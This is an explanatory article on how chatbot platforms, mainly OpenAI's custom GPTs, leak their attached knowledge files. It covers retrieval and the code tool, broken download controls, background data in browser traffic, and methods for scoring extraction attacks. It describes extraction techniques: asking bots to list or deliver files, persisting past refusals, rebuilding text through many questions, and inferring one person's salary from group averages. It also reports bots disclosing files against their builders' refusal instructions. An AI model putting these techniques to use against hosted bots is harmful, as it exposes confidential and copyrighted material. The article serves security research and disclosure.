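# Getting a Chatbot to Disclose Its Attached Documents: What Requests Reveal and Why Refusals Often Fail

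## How a chatbot comes to hold documents

Companies, universities and individuals now run chatbots that answer questions from particular documents, such as a product manual, a course reader or a firm's rules on leave. The large language model behind such a chatbot learned language from a vast body of text, but that text did not include last month's expenses policy. The usual way to supply the policy is to attach the file to the chatbot, so that anyone who uses the chatbot can draw on it. Since late 2023, users, journalists and researchers have found that many of these chatbots will also name the attached files, summarise them, recite passages or offer the originals for download. An ordinary request is often enough, even when the person who set up the chatbot instructed it in writing to refuse.

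A platform, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, supplies the model and the software around it. A builder configures a chatbot on the platform, attaches documents and lets users chat with it. Such a chatbot is called a hosted bot, and the attached documents are called knowledge files. Most of the research concerns custom GPTs, hosted bots that OpenAI introduced in November 2023 and that people can build without writing code. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also examined two other platforms, Poe and FlowGPT.

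OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* (as of 1 November 2026) lists the parts of a custom GPT as instructions, sample opening questions, knowledge, built-in capabilities such as web search, and connections to outside services. The instructions are the builder's share of the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the user's message. The knowledge is the set of attached files. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* (August 2026) recommends using knowledge for reference material, such as handbooks and "internal content". The same page advises builders who want the bot to quote its files to say so in the instructions. Quoting files is therefore an ordinary function of the product, and whether a given quotation is a leak depends on what the builder meant to share with users.

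A builder can't easily tell whether someone has been asking a public GPT for its files. Any signed-in user can open the GPT, and OpenAI does not let builders read users' conversations with it.

OpenAI's August 2026 page allows up to 20 files per GPT, each up to 512 megabytes. OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, as of June 2026, gives the same size limit but allows only 10 files. The FAQ also limits each text document to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 3,000 pages at OpenAI's conversion rate. OpenAI keeps knowledge files until the builder deletes the GPT, then removes them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons.

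### From the question to the reply

In an invented example, the personnel office of a mid-sized company builds a staff-handbook bot and attaches five text files: the general handbook, the leave policy, the expenses policy, a guide to pay grades, and notes for managers on disciplinary cases. These files are the bot's knowledge base. In the system prompt, the office tells the bot to answer employees' questions briefly and adds a refusal instruction, a sentence telling it not to reveal its files or instructions.

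Before anyone asks a question, the platform's software extracts the text of the five files and cuts it into 1,000 chunks, passages short enough to handle one at a time. For each chunk, the software computes an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. Passages on related subjects get similar lists. The software then stores the chunks and embeddings in a searchable index.

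An employee now asks how much leave a new father gets. The software computes an embedding for the question, compares it with the 1,000 in the index and picks the four chunks with the closest embeddings. *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence for custom GPTs and notes that the search matches meaning rather than keywords. It can therefore find a passage headed "paternity entitlement" even though the employee never used that phrase. The software then combines the system prompt, the four chunks and the question into the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes its reply. Engineers call this procedure retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

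The model receives only these four chunks, not the whole knowledge base. The other 996 stay in the index, and if the employee asks what they contain, the model can only guess. A different question brings up a different four, but the earlier ones remain available. According to OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?*, file content that ChatGPT has pulled into the context remains accessible for the life of the conversation.

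Four chunks per question is a simplification, especially for some products. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, as it stood in June 2026, describes a mixed method for business customers. The software puts up to 110,000 tokens of document text directly in the context and makes the rest available through a search index. If the documents together fall below that limit, the model gets all of them. If several documents together exceed it, the software divides 55,000 tokens equally among them, then another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each remains. Searches match both keywords and meaning. Some models run one search per message, while others typically run two or three in a row, using the results of each to guide the next.

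The difference is large for the staff-handbook bot. If a chunk averages 400 tokens, the five files come to 400,000 tokens, and four chunks are 1,600 tokens, or 0.4% of the text. Under the Enterprise method, the model would receive 110,000 tokens, more than a quarter of the text, before any search took place, including the whole of any file shorter than 11,000 tokens. A builder with a small knowledge base therefore cannot count on retrieval to keep most of it from the model. Many knowledge bases are not small, though. Shen and colleagues found that the knowledge files in the GPTs they tested averaged 117,686 tokens, so one average file would exceed the 110,000-token allowance. A few very long files may well raise that average.

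### The code tool

Hosted bots can also reach their files without using the index. Platforms often give the model a code tool, a closed-off workspace where it can run programs and open files. In custom GPTs, this tool is called Code Interpreter. It exists because short programs are more reliable than language models at arithmetic over long tables. OpenAI routinely sends spreadsheets to the tool, which can also work on any other type of file.

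Shen and colleagues report that when a builder turns on the code tool in a custom GPT, the platform puts all the knowledge files into the workspace as complete files. If the personnel office had turned on the tool, the model could run a program to open the notes on disciplinary cases and print them in full, regardless of the number of chunks or the quality of the search.

The tool also produces files for users to download, such as a chart or a cleaned-up table. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* tells builders whose bots fail to return downloadable files to check first that the code tool is on. A workspace that holds the original documents and can also issue download links needs some check on which files users can download. OpenAI had one when Shen and colleagues ran their tests. The builder could download a knowledge file through a link in the chat, but anyone else who clicked the link got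 an error message. This was an access control, a rule that software outside the model enforces, so it did not depend on the model refusing. It was badly made, however, and the researchers got past it in nearly all the bots they tested that had the tool.

In 2024, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT*, showed that Code Interpreter sessions were not isolated between GPTs, so files from a private GPT might become readable to another GPT that the same person used. The post advised builders with private files to turn Code Interpreter off, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have already turned it off by default for new GPTs.

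### What reaches the user

The employee sees a question and a reply, perhaps with the name of the source file. The system prompt, the retrieved chunks and the contents of the workspace are meant only for the model. Builders who attach confidential material rely on that separation, but in practice some of it has leaked through routes other than the model's output.

Shen and colleagues recorded the data that OpenAI's servers sent to the user's browser, including data the browser did not display. The data for a GPT's listing in the GPT Store, OpenAI's public directory, included the number and types of its knowledge files. The first message of every conversation included the files' titles and sizes. When the bot searched its files, further messages included their text, starting with the smallest file and stopping at a total of about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI later gave a similar figure, 110,000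 tokens, for its Enterprise product, which suggests that the browser received much the same text as the model. The model could not have prevented this by refusing, because the platform sent the data regardless of the model's reply.

More recent complaints concern the visible interface. On OpenAI's community forum, a builder asked in *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* why tapping a knowledge file's name under an answer opened the complete file in the ChatGPT iPhone app. The builder had tried this only with the account that owned the bot, so other users may not have had the same access. Another builder, who had sold access to a GPT, reported in *Chat-only users can open/copy Custom GPT Knowledge files in the file panel* that the files now appeared in a panel beside the chat, where customers could open and copy them. Both threads date from July 2026 or earlier. Each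 rests on one person's observation, and together they are stronger evidence of builders' uncertainty about what users can see than of a change in OpenAI's rules.

### November 2023

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in the first full week of November 2023. On 10 November, the technology news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) that users could download the files attached to these bots. Users had found that they could ask a bot what its maker had given it and then ask for the file. In the best-known case, Levels.fyi, a company that collects pay data, had attached a spreadsheet of salaries at technology firms so that its bot could draw graphs, and the bot offered the spreadsheet for download. The Decoder's writer got a file from his own GPT with a single request. When a bot refused, users could sometimes get the file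 by insisting.

The Levels.fyi case closely fits this mechanism. A bot that draws graphs from a spreadsheet needs the code tool, which holds the entire file. The company wanted to give users the results of calculations on the data, but the design also gave them a way to get the data itself.

The Decoder suggested that builders could add instructions against producing download links, but did not expect these to work reliably, and firmly advised keeping sensitive files out of the bot altogether. At first nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company considered the behaviour a fault. OpenAI made no comment, but by 14 November builders who uploaded a file saw a warning that "Conversations with your GPT may include file contents" and that files could be downloaded when Code Interpreter was on. The warning covered both routes to the files, retrieval and the code tool. It also shifted responsibility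 from OpenAI to builders, since anyone who then attached a confidential file with the tool on had, at least on paper, accepted the consequence.

That notice is hard to find in OpenAI's current documentation. The web address that used to hold the company's guide to knowledge files now holds its page on creating GPTs. The August 2026 version of that page explains what knowledge is for and how many files a builder may attach, but it does not warn about downloads or describe chunks or search. The 2023 warning appeared on the upload screen, so its absence from the help page does not show that OpenAI has withdrawn it, but a builder who prepares by reading the page will not see it.

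### How many bots hold files

The largest count comes from Shen and colleagues. They used descriptions of 651,022 GPTs, which an automated tool had collected on 17 July 2024 by searching the GPT Store for each of the 10,000 most common English words. Of these GPTs, 154,870 (23.79%) had knowledge files, with an average of four each. PDFs were the most common type, with 406,411 files, followed by Word documents and plain text files, with around 55,000 each.

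These figures describe bots that anyone could find by searching in English. Builders had reportedly created three million GPTs by January 2024, and those that a company keeps for its own staff, like the invented handbook bot, do not appear in the Store. It is unknown whether these internal bots hold files more often, but it seems likely because OpenAI recommends the feature for internal reference material. The share was somewhat lower among popular public bots. Yan and colleagues found files in 1,331 of 8,000 popular GPTs, about one in six.

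OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* state that most Enterprise customers lost the ability on 26 October 2026. The standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, with some exceptions in February 2027. The change will reach every ChatGPT plan, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, although the detailed dates apply to Enterprise. The replacement is the plugin, a package of instructions and connections to other services that users install in ChatGPT. Builders may be able to carry over a GPT's knowledge along with its instructions, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* at the end of November 2026, so many of the same documents are likely to end up attached to plugins.

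## Answering from a document, listing it, quoting it and handing it over

When people say that a hosted bot "leaked its files", they may mean that it named them, described them, recited a paragraph or gave the user the original PDF. These acts differ in how much they reveal and in which part of the system carries them out, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

| Act | What the bot does | What the user learns | What supplies it |
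|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Replies to a question with facts from a file | The facts in the reply | Search finds the chunks and the model words the reply |
| Listing | Gives the names of its files, sometimes with their number, types or sizes | Which documents the builder attached | The platform's opening message, the labels on search results, or the code tool |
| Summarising | Describes what a file covers, in new words | The file's subjects and main points | Search, or the whole text if it fits in the context |
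| Quoting | Repeats a passage word for word | The exact wording | The model copies text from its context, or the code tool prints it |
| Delivering | Gives the user a copy of the file itself | Everything in the file | The code tool and the platform's download service |

The bot is meant to answer questions from its documents. According to Yan and colleagues, the model in a custom GPT adjusts or condenses the retrieved text to fit the question. A new father who asks the staff-handbook bot about leave might learn that he gets three weeks, without seeing the policy's wording or finding out that the personnel office also attached notes on disciplinary cases.

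He would learn about those notes from a list of the files. File names can be informative even though they contain none of the text. An employee who sees a file called "Redundancies, spring 2027" has learned something important without opening it. A summary reveals more, because the user doesn't need to know what to ask. Its quality depends on how much of the file is in the context.

Quoting differs from summarising only in that the words match the original, and a user who has never seen the original can't check that they do. Handing over the file removes that doubt, and often reveals more than the visible text. A spreadsheet can have hidden columns and formulas, and a Word document can have deleted sentences, reviewers' comments and its authors' names.

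Shen and colleagues divided the data that can leak more finely, into seven kinds: a file's internal identifier, type, size, title, content, the number of files, and the original file. They considered titles, content and original files particularly sensitive, but added that for a bot with patients' medical records even an identifier could matter, since someone might use it to work out whose record it was. How serious each act is depends on the document, as three cases show.

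### A public FAQ, a textbook and a salary list

Suppose a museum gives its chatbot the list of frequently asked questions from its website. All five acts are harmless, because they give users only what they could already read. The museum might even want the bot to offer the file. It only needs to check that the attached version is the published one, without the staff's comments in the margin.

Suppose a university pays a publisher to use a chemistry textbook in a tutoring bot. The licence allows the bot to explain the material to students but not to redistribute the book. If a student asks why ice floats, the bot can answer with an explanation based on chapter 4. Copyright protects an author's wording, not the facts, so explanations in new words are mostly safe, and so are summaries of moderate length. Quoting is harder to judge. Quoting a two-line definition is ordinary teaching, but a student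 who gets a whole chapter, one page at a time, no longer needs to buy the book, even though each reply may look acceptable on its own. Giving the student the PDF is clearly redistribution, which the licence doesn't allow.

In the salary case, the personnel office adds a spreadsheet of every employee's pay to the staff-handbook bot so that staff can ask for the average salary in their grade. If a colleague asks what Priya earns and the bot replies "£47,000", it has disclosed the most sensitive information in the file by answering a question, without quoting the file or handing it over.

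Even if the office forbids answers about individuals and allows only averages, a user can still work out one person's salary. If the five designers earn £41,000 on average, and the four designers other than Priya earn £39,500 on average, the totals are £205,000 and £158,000, so Priya earns £47,000. Statistical offices have known about this problem for decades, so they withhold figures about very small groups and check whether subtracting one published total from another would reveal a withheld figure.

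In November 2023, The Decoder distinguished between a bot that uses a file's information for its task and a bot that releases the file itself. This distinction works for the textbook, where the publisher sells the text as a whole and individual facts are free to use, but not for the salaries, where each fact is confidential on its own. It also doesn't account for who is asking. Priya and her manager are both allowed to know her salary, but an attached file is the same for everyone who uses the bot.

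### Why a bot that answers everything can't keep a secret

Some builders want the bot to answer any question about a text truthfully while keeping the text secret. These goals contradict each other no matter how well the model follows instructions.

If a chatbot truthfully answers any question about a 10,000-word leave policy, a user can reconstruct the whole text without the bot ever quoting a sentence. The user can ask for the first word, then the second, and have the full policy after 10,000 answers. Limiting the bot to "yes" and "no" only makes the process longer. If every word comes from a dictionary of 65,536 words, each well-chosen question can halve the number of candidates, so 16 answers identify a word and 160,000 identify the text.

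Real bots are more limited. A model that receives only a few chunks can't say which word is number 6,412, and a builder can forbid questions about wording. A weaker version of the argument still holds, and it matters more in practice. Suppose the leave policy consists of 150 rules, and the bot answers only questions about what the rules are. Each rule is the answer to a question that some employee could reasonably ask. A person who has all 150 answers knows everything in the policy and can write an equivalent one. The original wording is still secret, but that protects little of value in a leave policy.

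A rule against long quotations helps protect a novel or a textbook, where the wording is valuable. It does less for a price list, a set of salaries or a method that a consultant sells, because the content itself is valuable and the bot discloses some of it with every correct answer. A builder with such a file has to decide which facts the bot may tell to whom. An instruction not to reveal "the files" doesn't settle this, because one employee may be allowed to know what a sentence in a company policy says when another is not.

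### Delivering the original

This argument does not apply to downloads. A bot can answer every question about a spreadsheet without letting anyone download it, so a platform could allow answers and block downloads. OpenAI tried to do this, and Shen and colleagues tested how well the block worked.

The researchers picked 450 GPTs at random from those with knowledge files. The code tool was on in 296 of them, and 284 of these (95.95%) released original files to a user who wasn't the builder. None of the 154 GPTs without the tool did. In total, the researchers got 1,177 of the 1,266 files from GPTs with the tool and none of the 587 from the others.

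The gap is far too large to be due to chance. With a sample of 296, the margin of error on the 95.95% is about two percentage points. The true rate behind the zero out of 154 could be as high as 2%, but zero is the expected result because a bot without the workspace has no copy of the original to give out.

Across the GPT Store, 83,208 GPTs had both files and the code tool. Shen and colleagues estimated that about 79,838 of them, with 388,656 files, were at risk. The tool was on in 66% of the GPTs they sampled but only 54% of all GPTs with files. This difference doesn't undermine the estimate much, because it uses only the share at risk among sampled GPTs that had the tool.

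The download failed in 12 of the 296 bots. Six had a technical fault that broke download links for every file, including users' own uploads. In the other six, the model followed the builder's instruction to refuse. So when download links worked, only a refusal by the model prevented a user from getting the original file, and few builders had instructed the model to refuse.

#### The cause

OpenAI blocked downloads with a check that returned an error to anyone but the builder. In an earlier study, Zejun Zhang and colleagues had tried to download the original files with little success and suspected unknown problems in ChatGPT's servers. Shen and colleagues concluded that this check had been the obstacle.

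OpenAI's software checked a user's permission to access the original file but not material that the code tool derived from it, which could have the same content. Security engineers call this kind of mistake broken access control. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software weaknesses, put it first on its 2021 list of web application risks.

The obvious fix is for every output to inherit the restrictions of its source files. That would be easy for a tool that only stores files, but the code tool exists to produce derived material. Users are supposed to be able to download a chart of average salaries made from the salary spreadsheet, but a "cleaned" version of the spreadsheet contains nearly everything in the original. Blocking all such outputs would make the tool much less useful. If the platform allows some, it has to judge how much of the original each one contains.

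#### Whether OpenAI has fixed it

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the flaw has been fixed. The researchers reported it to the company, which acknowledged the report. Their paper, published at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, doesn't mention a fix. OpenAI's current troubleshooting page doesn't mention any change in how knowledge files are protected. Companies often repair flaws without announcing it, so these omissions are weak evidence either way. Repeating the 2025 test would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

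OpenAI did announce one related repair. InfoQ (2024), a news site for software developers, reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had patched flaws, found by the security company Adversa AI, that let people trick GPTs into revealing their prompts and the content of uploaded documents. That patch can't have fixed the download flaw, because downloads still worked on the GPTs that Shen and colleagues sampled from Store data of July 2024.

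OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, so the question will soon be how plugins protect the reference files that builders move into them. The 2025 test can't be used to judge this because it covered only custom GPTs.

### What was in the files

The downloads also let Shen and colleagues see what builders had attached. Two of the researchers separately reviewed each of 566 PDFs, agreed on 94.70% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 163 (28.80%) to infringe copyright, 365 to be potentially legitimate and 38 to be unclear.

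They found digital copies of books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000. They also list internal "annual information forms" of a listed company worth about $400 million. Listed companies in Canada publicly file reports with that name, so these forms may have been less secret than the description suggests.

Shen and colleagues labelled a file as infringing if it contained an explicit notice against reproduction. They classed lecture slides, research papers and files under certain open licences as potentially legitimate, and files with a copyright symbol but no such notice as unclear. They regard the result as an approximate lower bound, because some of the unclear files and research papers may infringe too.

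The figure might also be too high, because a notice inside a book shows that the publisher restricts copying, but not whether the builder had permission. The university with the licensed chemistry textbook would have counted as an infringer, and so would a publisher that attached its own book. Such cases are probably rare among hobbyists' bots in a public store, so the estimate of more than a quarter is plausible, though it is based on notices and is not a legal finding about 163 builders.

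When a builder attaches a pirated textbook and a stranger downloads it, the builder loses little, but the publisher loses a sale. Publishers had complained about textbooks in GPTs by 2024. Shen and colleagues argue that American copyright law requires OpenAI to remove infringing files promptly and that its efforts have been inadequate. Removal is difficult partly because publishers can search a website for copies of their books but can't see which files a bot holds unless the bot or the platform discloses them.

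### Leaks that need no persuasion

The platform can disclose files even when nobody asks for them. Shen and colleagues sent some GPTs a request for a list of files and others a message containing only a space. They saw no difference in the file data that OpenAI's servers sent to users' browsers in the background.

They collected 11,820 such background messages from 1,466 GPTs, made up of most of the 1,000 with the most conversations and most of another 500 chosen at random. The messages included the text of 55.3% of these bots' knowledge files. The share was 89% for documents in the current Word format (320 of 360), 79% for plain text files and 51% for PDFs, while images, videos and compressed archives did not appear. Because the software sent the smallest files first, a three-page price list was more likely to reach a user's browser than a 600-page manual.

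Yan and colleagues independently found the same leak in popular GPTs. Of the 1,331 bots with files, 165 were unavailable and 24 gave no usable response. The researchers recorded the traffic of the other 1,142 and recovered 3,645 files from 618 of them, or 54%. Most of the files were PDFs (2,282), and the contents included a bank's internal records of audited transactions. The leak was most common in bots for lifestyle advice, at 59%, and rare in bots for writing, at about 3%.

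Some bots listed more files in conversation than the traffic contained. One named ten, but only five were in the traffic. Yan and colleagues suggest that some GPTs used a setting that marks the file list as hidden. The size limit is a simpler explanation, at least for the bot with ten files, since text beyond 100,000 tokens never left the server. Shen and colleagues also print an example in which the setting is on but the file list is still present.

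Engineers call this mistake excessive data exposure. A server sends more data than the page needs and relies on the browser, which the user controls, to hide the rest. OWASP ranked it third in its 2019 list of weaknesses in the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The page that introduces a GPT doesn't need the number and types of the GPT's files, so OpenAI could have left them out without changing what users see.

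Shen and colleagues could read file content in the background messages even for the six bots that refused to hand over the original files. They learned from the leaked content that all six builders had explicitly forbidden disclosure.

Poe and FlowGPT handled attached files differently from OpenAI. Shen and colleagues built test bots with four harmless files each on both platforms. They found no file data in FlowGPT's listings or traffic. On Poe, any user could press a button under a reply to see the titles and content of its sources. This exposes the text as much as OpenAI's hidden messages did, but a builder who tries out the bot will see the button and can decide what to attach.

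### Whether disclosure is a flaw

Builders and researchers disagree about how much of this is wrong. Some hold that attaching a file to a public bot amounts to publishing it. In the forum thread *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, a builder explained that the bot should use the proprietary data in its files to answer questions but never show it. The reply was that there is no reasonable way to protect such files and that builders should treat them as "public access".

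OpenAI's upload warning of November 2023 supports this view, and OpenAI's present guide to building GPTs doesn't promise secrecy either.

A builder can apply the same principle to a private bot with much less risk. Arizona State University's *CreateAI Builder*, a guide for people who make bots on the university's platform, says that other users can reach uploaded content only if they have access to the bot. The builder then has to decide who may open the bot, and software can enforce that decision. The builder can assume that anyone with access may see the uploaded content.

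The opposing view is that OpenAI failed to enforce its own restriction. Shen and colleagues classify the download flaw as broken access control. Their strongest evidence is OpenAI's own error message, since a company that regarded the files as published would have had no reason to stop users from downloading them. Yan and colleagues also hold the platform responsible and call for finer permissions, so that only authorised people and systems can reach a given file.

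Builders have also written instructions against disclosure. One instruction recovered by Shen and colleagues forbids revealing "details of the uploaded knowledge under any circumstances". Yan and colleagues quote a builder who required a fixed refusal whenever a user asked for a list of files or a download link. They point out that a competitor could use leaked files to copy a commercial bot, and a fraudster could build a convincing imitation to collect its users' passwords.

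*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 1,200 bots on six platforms. About 52% of the bots that revealed their system prompts had instructions not to. That figure is only about system prompts, and a builder who guards the prompt may not care about the files. However, 4.7% of the leaked prompts exposed knowledge base content, including private documents.

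A builder's wish to keep files confidential doesn't by itself create a duty for the platform. If someone pins a confidential letter to a public noticeboard with a note asking people not to read it, the board's owner can't correct that mistake. The publication view is mostly right for answering, summarising and quoting, because the builder asked the platform to let the bot talk about the files, and a bot that does so will reveal their content to people who ask enough questions.

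There is a much stronger case for calling downloads and background traffic flaws, because a chatbot needs neither to answer questions. The upload warning did cover downloads, so a builder who read it and left the code tool on had some notice. But even when a builder followed the warning's suggestion and turned the tool off, OpenAI's servers still sent the text of short files to every user's browser with the first message. The warning also doesn't resolve the matter for the publishers of the 163 books and manuals, who never saw it.

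#### How vendors responded

The platforms were divided in the same way. Yang and colleagues reported leaked system prompts to six companies, which all acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability and paid bounties. OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent assigned it no severity rating.

OpenAI's bug bounty policy excludes "model safety issues" because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", which is a reason to treat such cases differently from ordinary faults. In a statement to *Wired* about leaking GPTs, which InfoQ reproduced, the company likewise described a continuing effort to make its models more robust while keeping them useful.

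This reasoning applies when someone talks a model into reciting its instructions, since no single line of code is at fault and the next version may behave differently. It doesn't apply to the download flaw or the background messages, where ordinary software sent data to people who should not have had it. Engineers can fix that software without changing the model.

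## What counts as a successful extraction

Suppose a user asks the staff-handbook bot which files it holds, and the bot lists the general handbook, the leave policy, the expenses policy and a policy on remote working. The personnel office never attached a policy on remote working, and the list omits the guide to pay grades and the notes on disciplinary cases, the two files the office most wants to keep private. A researcher testing thousands of bots might still record the reply as a leak.

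Models make up file names because they write plausible text whether or not they have the facts. Many companies have a remote-working policy, so that title is a good guess for a bot of this kind. The missing titles may be absent because the context contains no full list of files, and the model named only those whose labels came with the retrieved chunks. Four chunks can come from at most four files.

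### Text the model already knew

Even an accurate quotation may not come from the attached file. Models memorize some books almost word for word during training, so a bot with a famous novel attached could recite it without using the file. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

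Commercial models can also reproduce books from memory. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attached no files and asked several models to continue the same novel from its opening words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, counting only long, nearly word-for-word stretches. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% after thousands of altered requests, then refused to continue. The problem seems limited to very well-known works, since most experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. A model is therefore very unlikely to have memorised a mid-sized company's leave policy.

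Researchers can rule out the possibility that a model is reciting its training data by attaching text written after its training ended. Qi, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), using 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023. When they repeated the test with the Harry Potter novels, three Llama 2 models copied the text more closely, scoring an average of 9.4 points higher on a 100-point measure of word overlap. The researchers suspected that the models had seen the novels in training. The questions may also have contributed to the difference, because GPT-4 wrote questions to fit the novels, while the Wikipedia test used old questions that had little to do with the articles.

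A control group is a more general solution. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test when a matching passage shows that a model memorised its training data. The researchers gave a model the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of comparable passages it had never seen, then checked whether it continued with the original words. For continuations of 10 tokens, it matched the unseen passages about 24% as often as the training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recitations were predictable phrases.

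A researcher can check an apparent leak from an attached file by asking an identical bot without the file the same questions. If that bot also writes that employees should tell their manager about an absence as soon as possible, that sentence in the first bot's answer is not evidence of a leak.

### Checking a list of files

To check a reply properly, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which files the bot holds and what they contain. Researchers who build their own test bots have this from the start. For other people's bots, Shen and colleagues got it from the background messages that OpenAI's servers sent to the browser. They confirmed that the file identifiers and titles in the opening message matched those in the later search messages. They then asked the bots to list all their files and compared the titles in the replies with the real ones.

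Such a list can be scored by precision, the share of the named files that are real, and recall, the share of the real files that the bot named. The staff-handbook bot named four titles, three of them real, so its precision is 0.75. It holds five files, so its recall is 0.60. Neither measure is enough on its own. A bot that named only the general handbook would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.20, while a list of 50 likely titles might include all five real ones but have a precision of 0.10. The F1 score combines the two measures by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.67 for the handbook bot.

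Shen and colleagues reported these results:

| Bots | Files | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the code tool | 4,515 | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.842 | 0.854 |
| Without the code tool | 2,005 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.661 |

Accuracy equals recall in both rows, so accuracy is probably the share of real titles that appeared in the replies. That share is about five in six for bots with the code tool and two in three for bots without it. Shen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to partial lists and invented files. The request's wording may explain some of the gap, because it asked for the contents of the code tool's folder, which bots without the tool do not have.

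Most of the titles were genuine, even from bots without the tool, so bots do disclose their file lists. But a study that accepted every title would have been wrong about nearly one in three from those bots and about one in eight from bots with it. According to Shen and colleagues, three earlier studies, of 216, 1,000 and 7,706 GPTs, did not check their results against ground truth.

Yan and colleagues used a looser test. Their software counted a reply as a disclosure unless it contained a refusal or a statement that the bot had no files. This is practical for more than a thousand bots, but it counts an invented file list as a leak. A rule like this can also miss real leaks, because a refusal such as "I can't share the notes on disciplinary cases" confirms that the notes exist. By this test, requests written as computer commands exposed 5,306 files, while the background traffic contained 3,645.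 Some of the extra files were probably real ones that the size limit kept out of the traffic, but others may have been invented, and the test can't separate the two.

Scoring errors can change a success rate considerably. Suppose half of all bots give a real list, and the scoring software counts every one as a success. If it also counts 30% of the other replies because they contain invented titles, the measured rate is 65% instead of 50%.

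Such errors can also make platforms appear to differ when they don't. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two systems that both fail in 50% of cases. An automatic judge is right 80% of the time on each system but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They study jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), but the same arithmetic applies to leaked files.

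Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, count an extraction as successful if another language model judges the reply informative and the search returned at least one of the targeted passages. The second condition excludes replies that the model invented with nothing relevant in its context. Meeting both conditions still doesn't prove disclosure, because a model can receive the right passage and write something else.

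### Measuring a quotation

When researchers have the original text, they can measure how much of it a reply repeats. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the original gives the share that the reply reproduced.

Suppose the leave policy says, "Fathers may take three weeks of paid leave after birth." If the bot repeats the sentence but changes "three" to "two", nine of the ten words match and the ROUGE-L score is 0.90, although the reply gets the rule wrong. If it replies, "A new dad gets twenty-one days off with full pay", no words match and the score is 0, although the reply discloses the rule. ROUGE-L is therefore suitable for a textbook, but much less so for a leave policy or a list of salaries.

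The measured success rate also depends on how closely the output must match the original. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested whether models would reveal their system prompts. It counted a prompt as approximately extracted if the ROUGE-L score, a measure of text overlap, was at least 90%, and as exactly extracted if every sentence appeared word for word. GPT-4 revealed 86.0% of prompts by the approximate standard and 63.3% by the exact one. For one version of Vicuna, an open model, the figures were 94.2% and 42.5%. A copy with a changed capital letter or an extra space fails the exact standard, so the approximate figures are probably closer to what a user would learn.

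Other measures compare meaning, usually through embeddings, so a paraphrase can score well. They are poor at showing whether the model copied anything, and a reply with a wrong number can still score highly because it is about the same subject. Their scales can also mislead. Qi, Zhang and colleagues scored ten models with ROUGE-L and with BERTScore, a measure of meaning. ROUGE-L scores ranged from 46 to 99 out of 100, but BERTScores ranged only from 88 to nearly 100. SOLAR scored lowest on both, and its BERTScore of 88 doesn't mean that 88% of the text leaked.

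Qi, Sahu and colleagues report both kinds of measure for this reason. In their tests on medical questions and answers in Vietnamese, two methods that demanded copies scored about 99 and 100 out of 100 on word overlap, while a method that asked only ordinary questions scored 2. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. For answers that blend several passages, the published formula compares the answer once with all the passages together and then divides the score by the number of passages, so even a perfect copy of ten passages could score no more than 10.

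#### Without the original

Researchers sometimes have no original to compare an extraction with. In that situation, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito sent many differently worded requests and checked whether the replies agreed, since a model is less likely to invent the same long text repeatedly. They trained a second model to judge extractions by this agreement, and for most of the models they tested, more than 90% of the extractions it accepted were correct.

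*Just Ask* (2026) compares a system prompt extracted from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with the version xAI had released, and reports a semantic similarity of 0.89. This is evidence that the general content of the extraction is accurate, but not that every sentence is.

Getting the same answer from repeated requests is weaker evidence of extraction for file names than for long prompts, because a model may make the same obvious guess every time. A novel the model memorised in training will also come out the same on each request, whether or not the novel is attached.

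### The number of tries

If a request works 40% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that three tries all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 78.4%, and with ten tries it is 99.4%. In general, if one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

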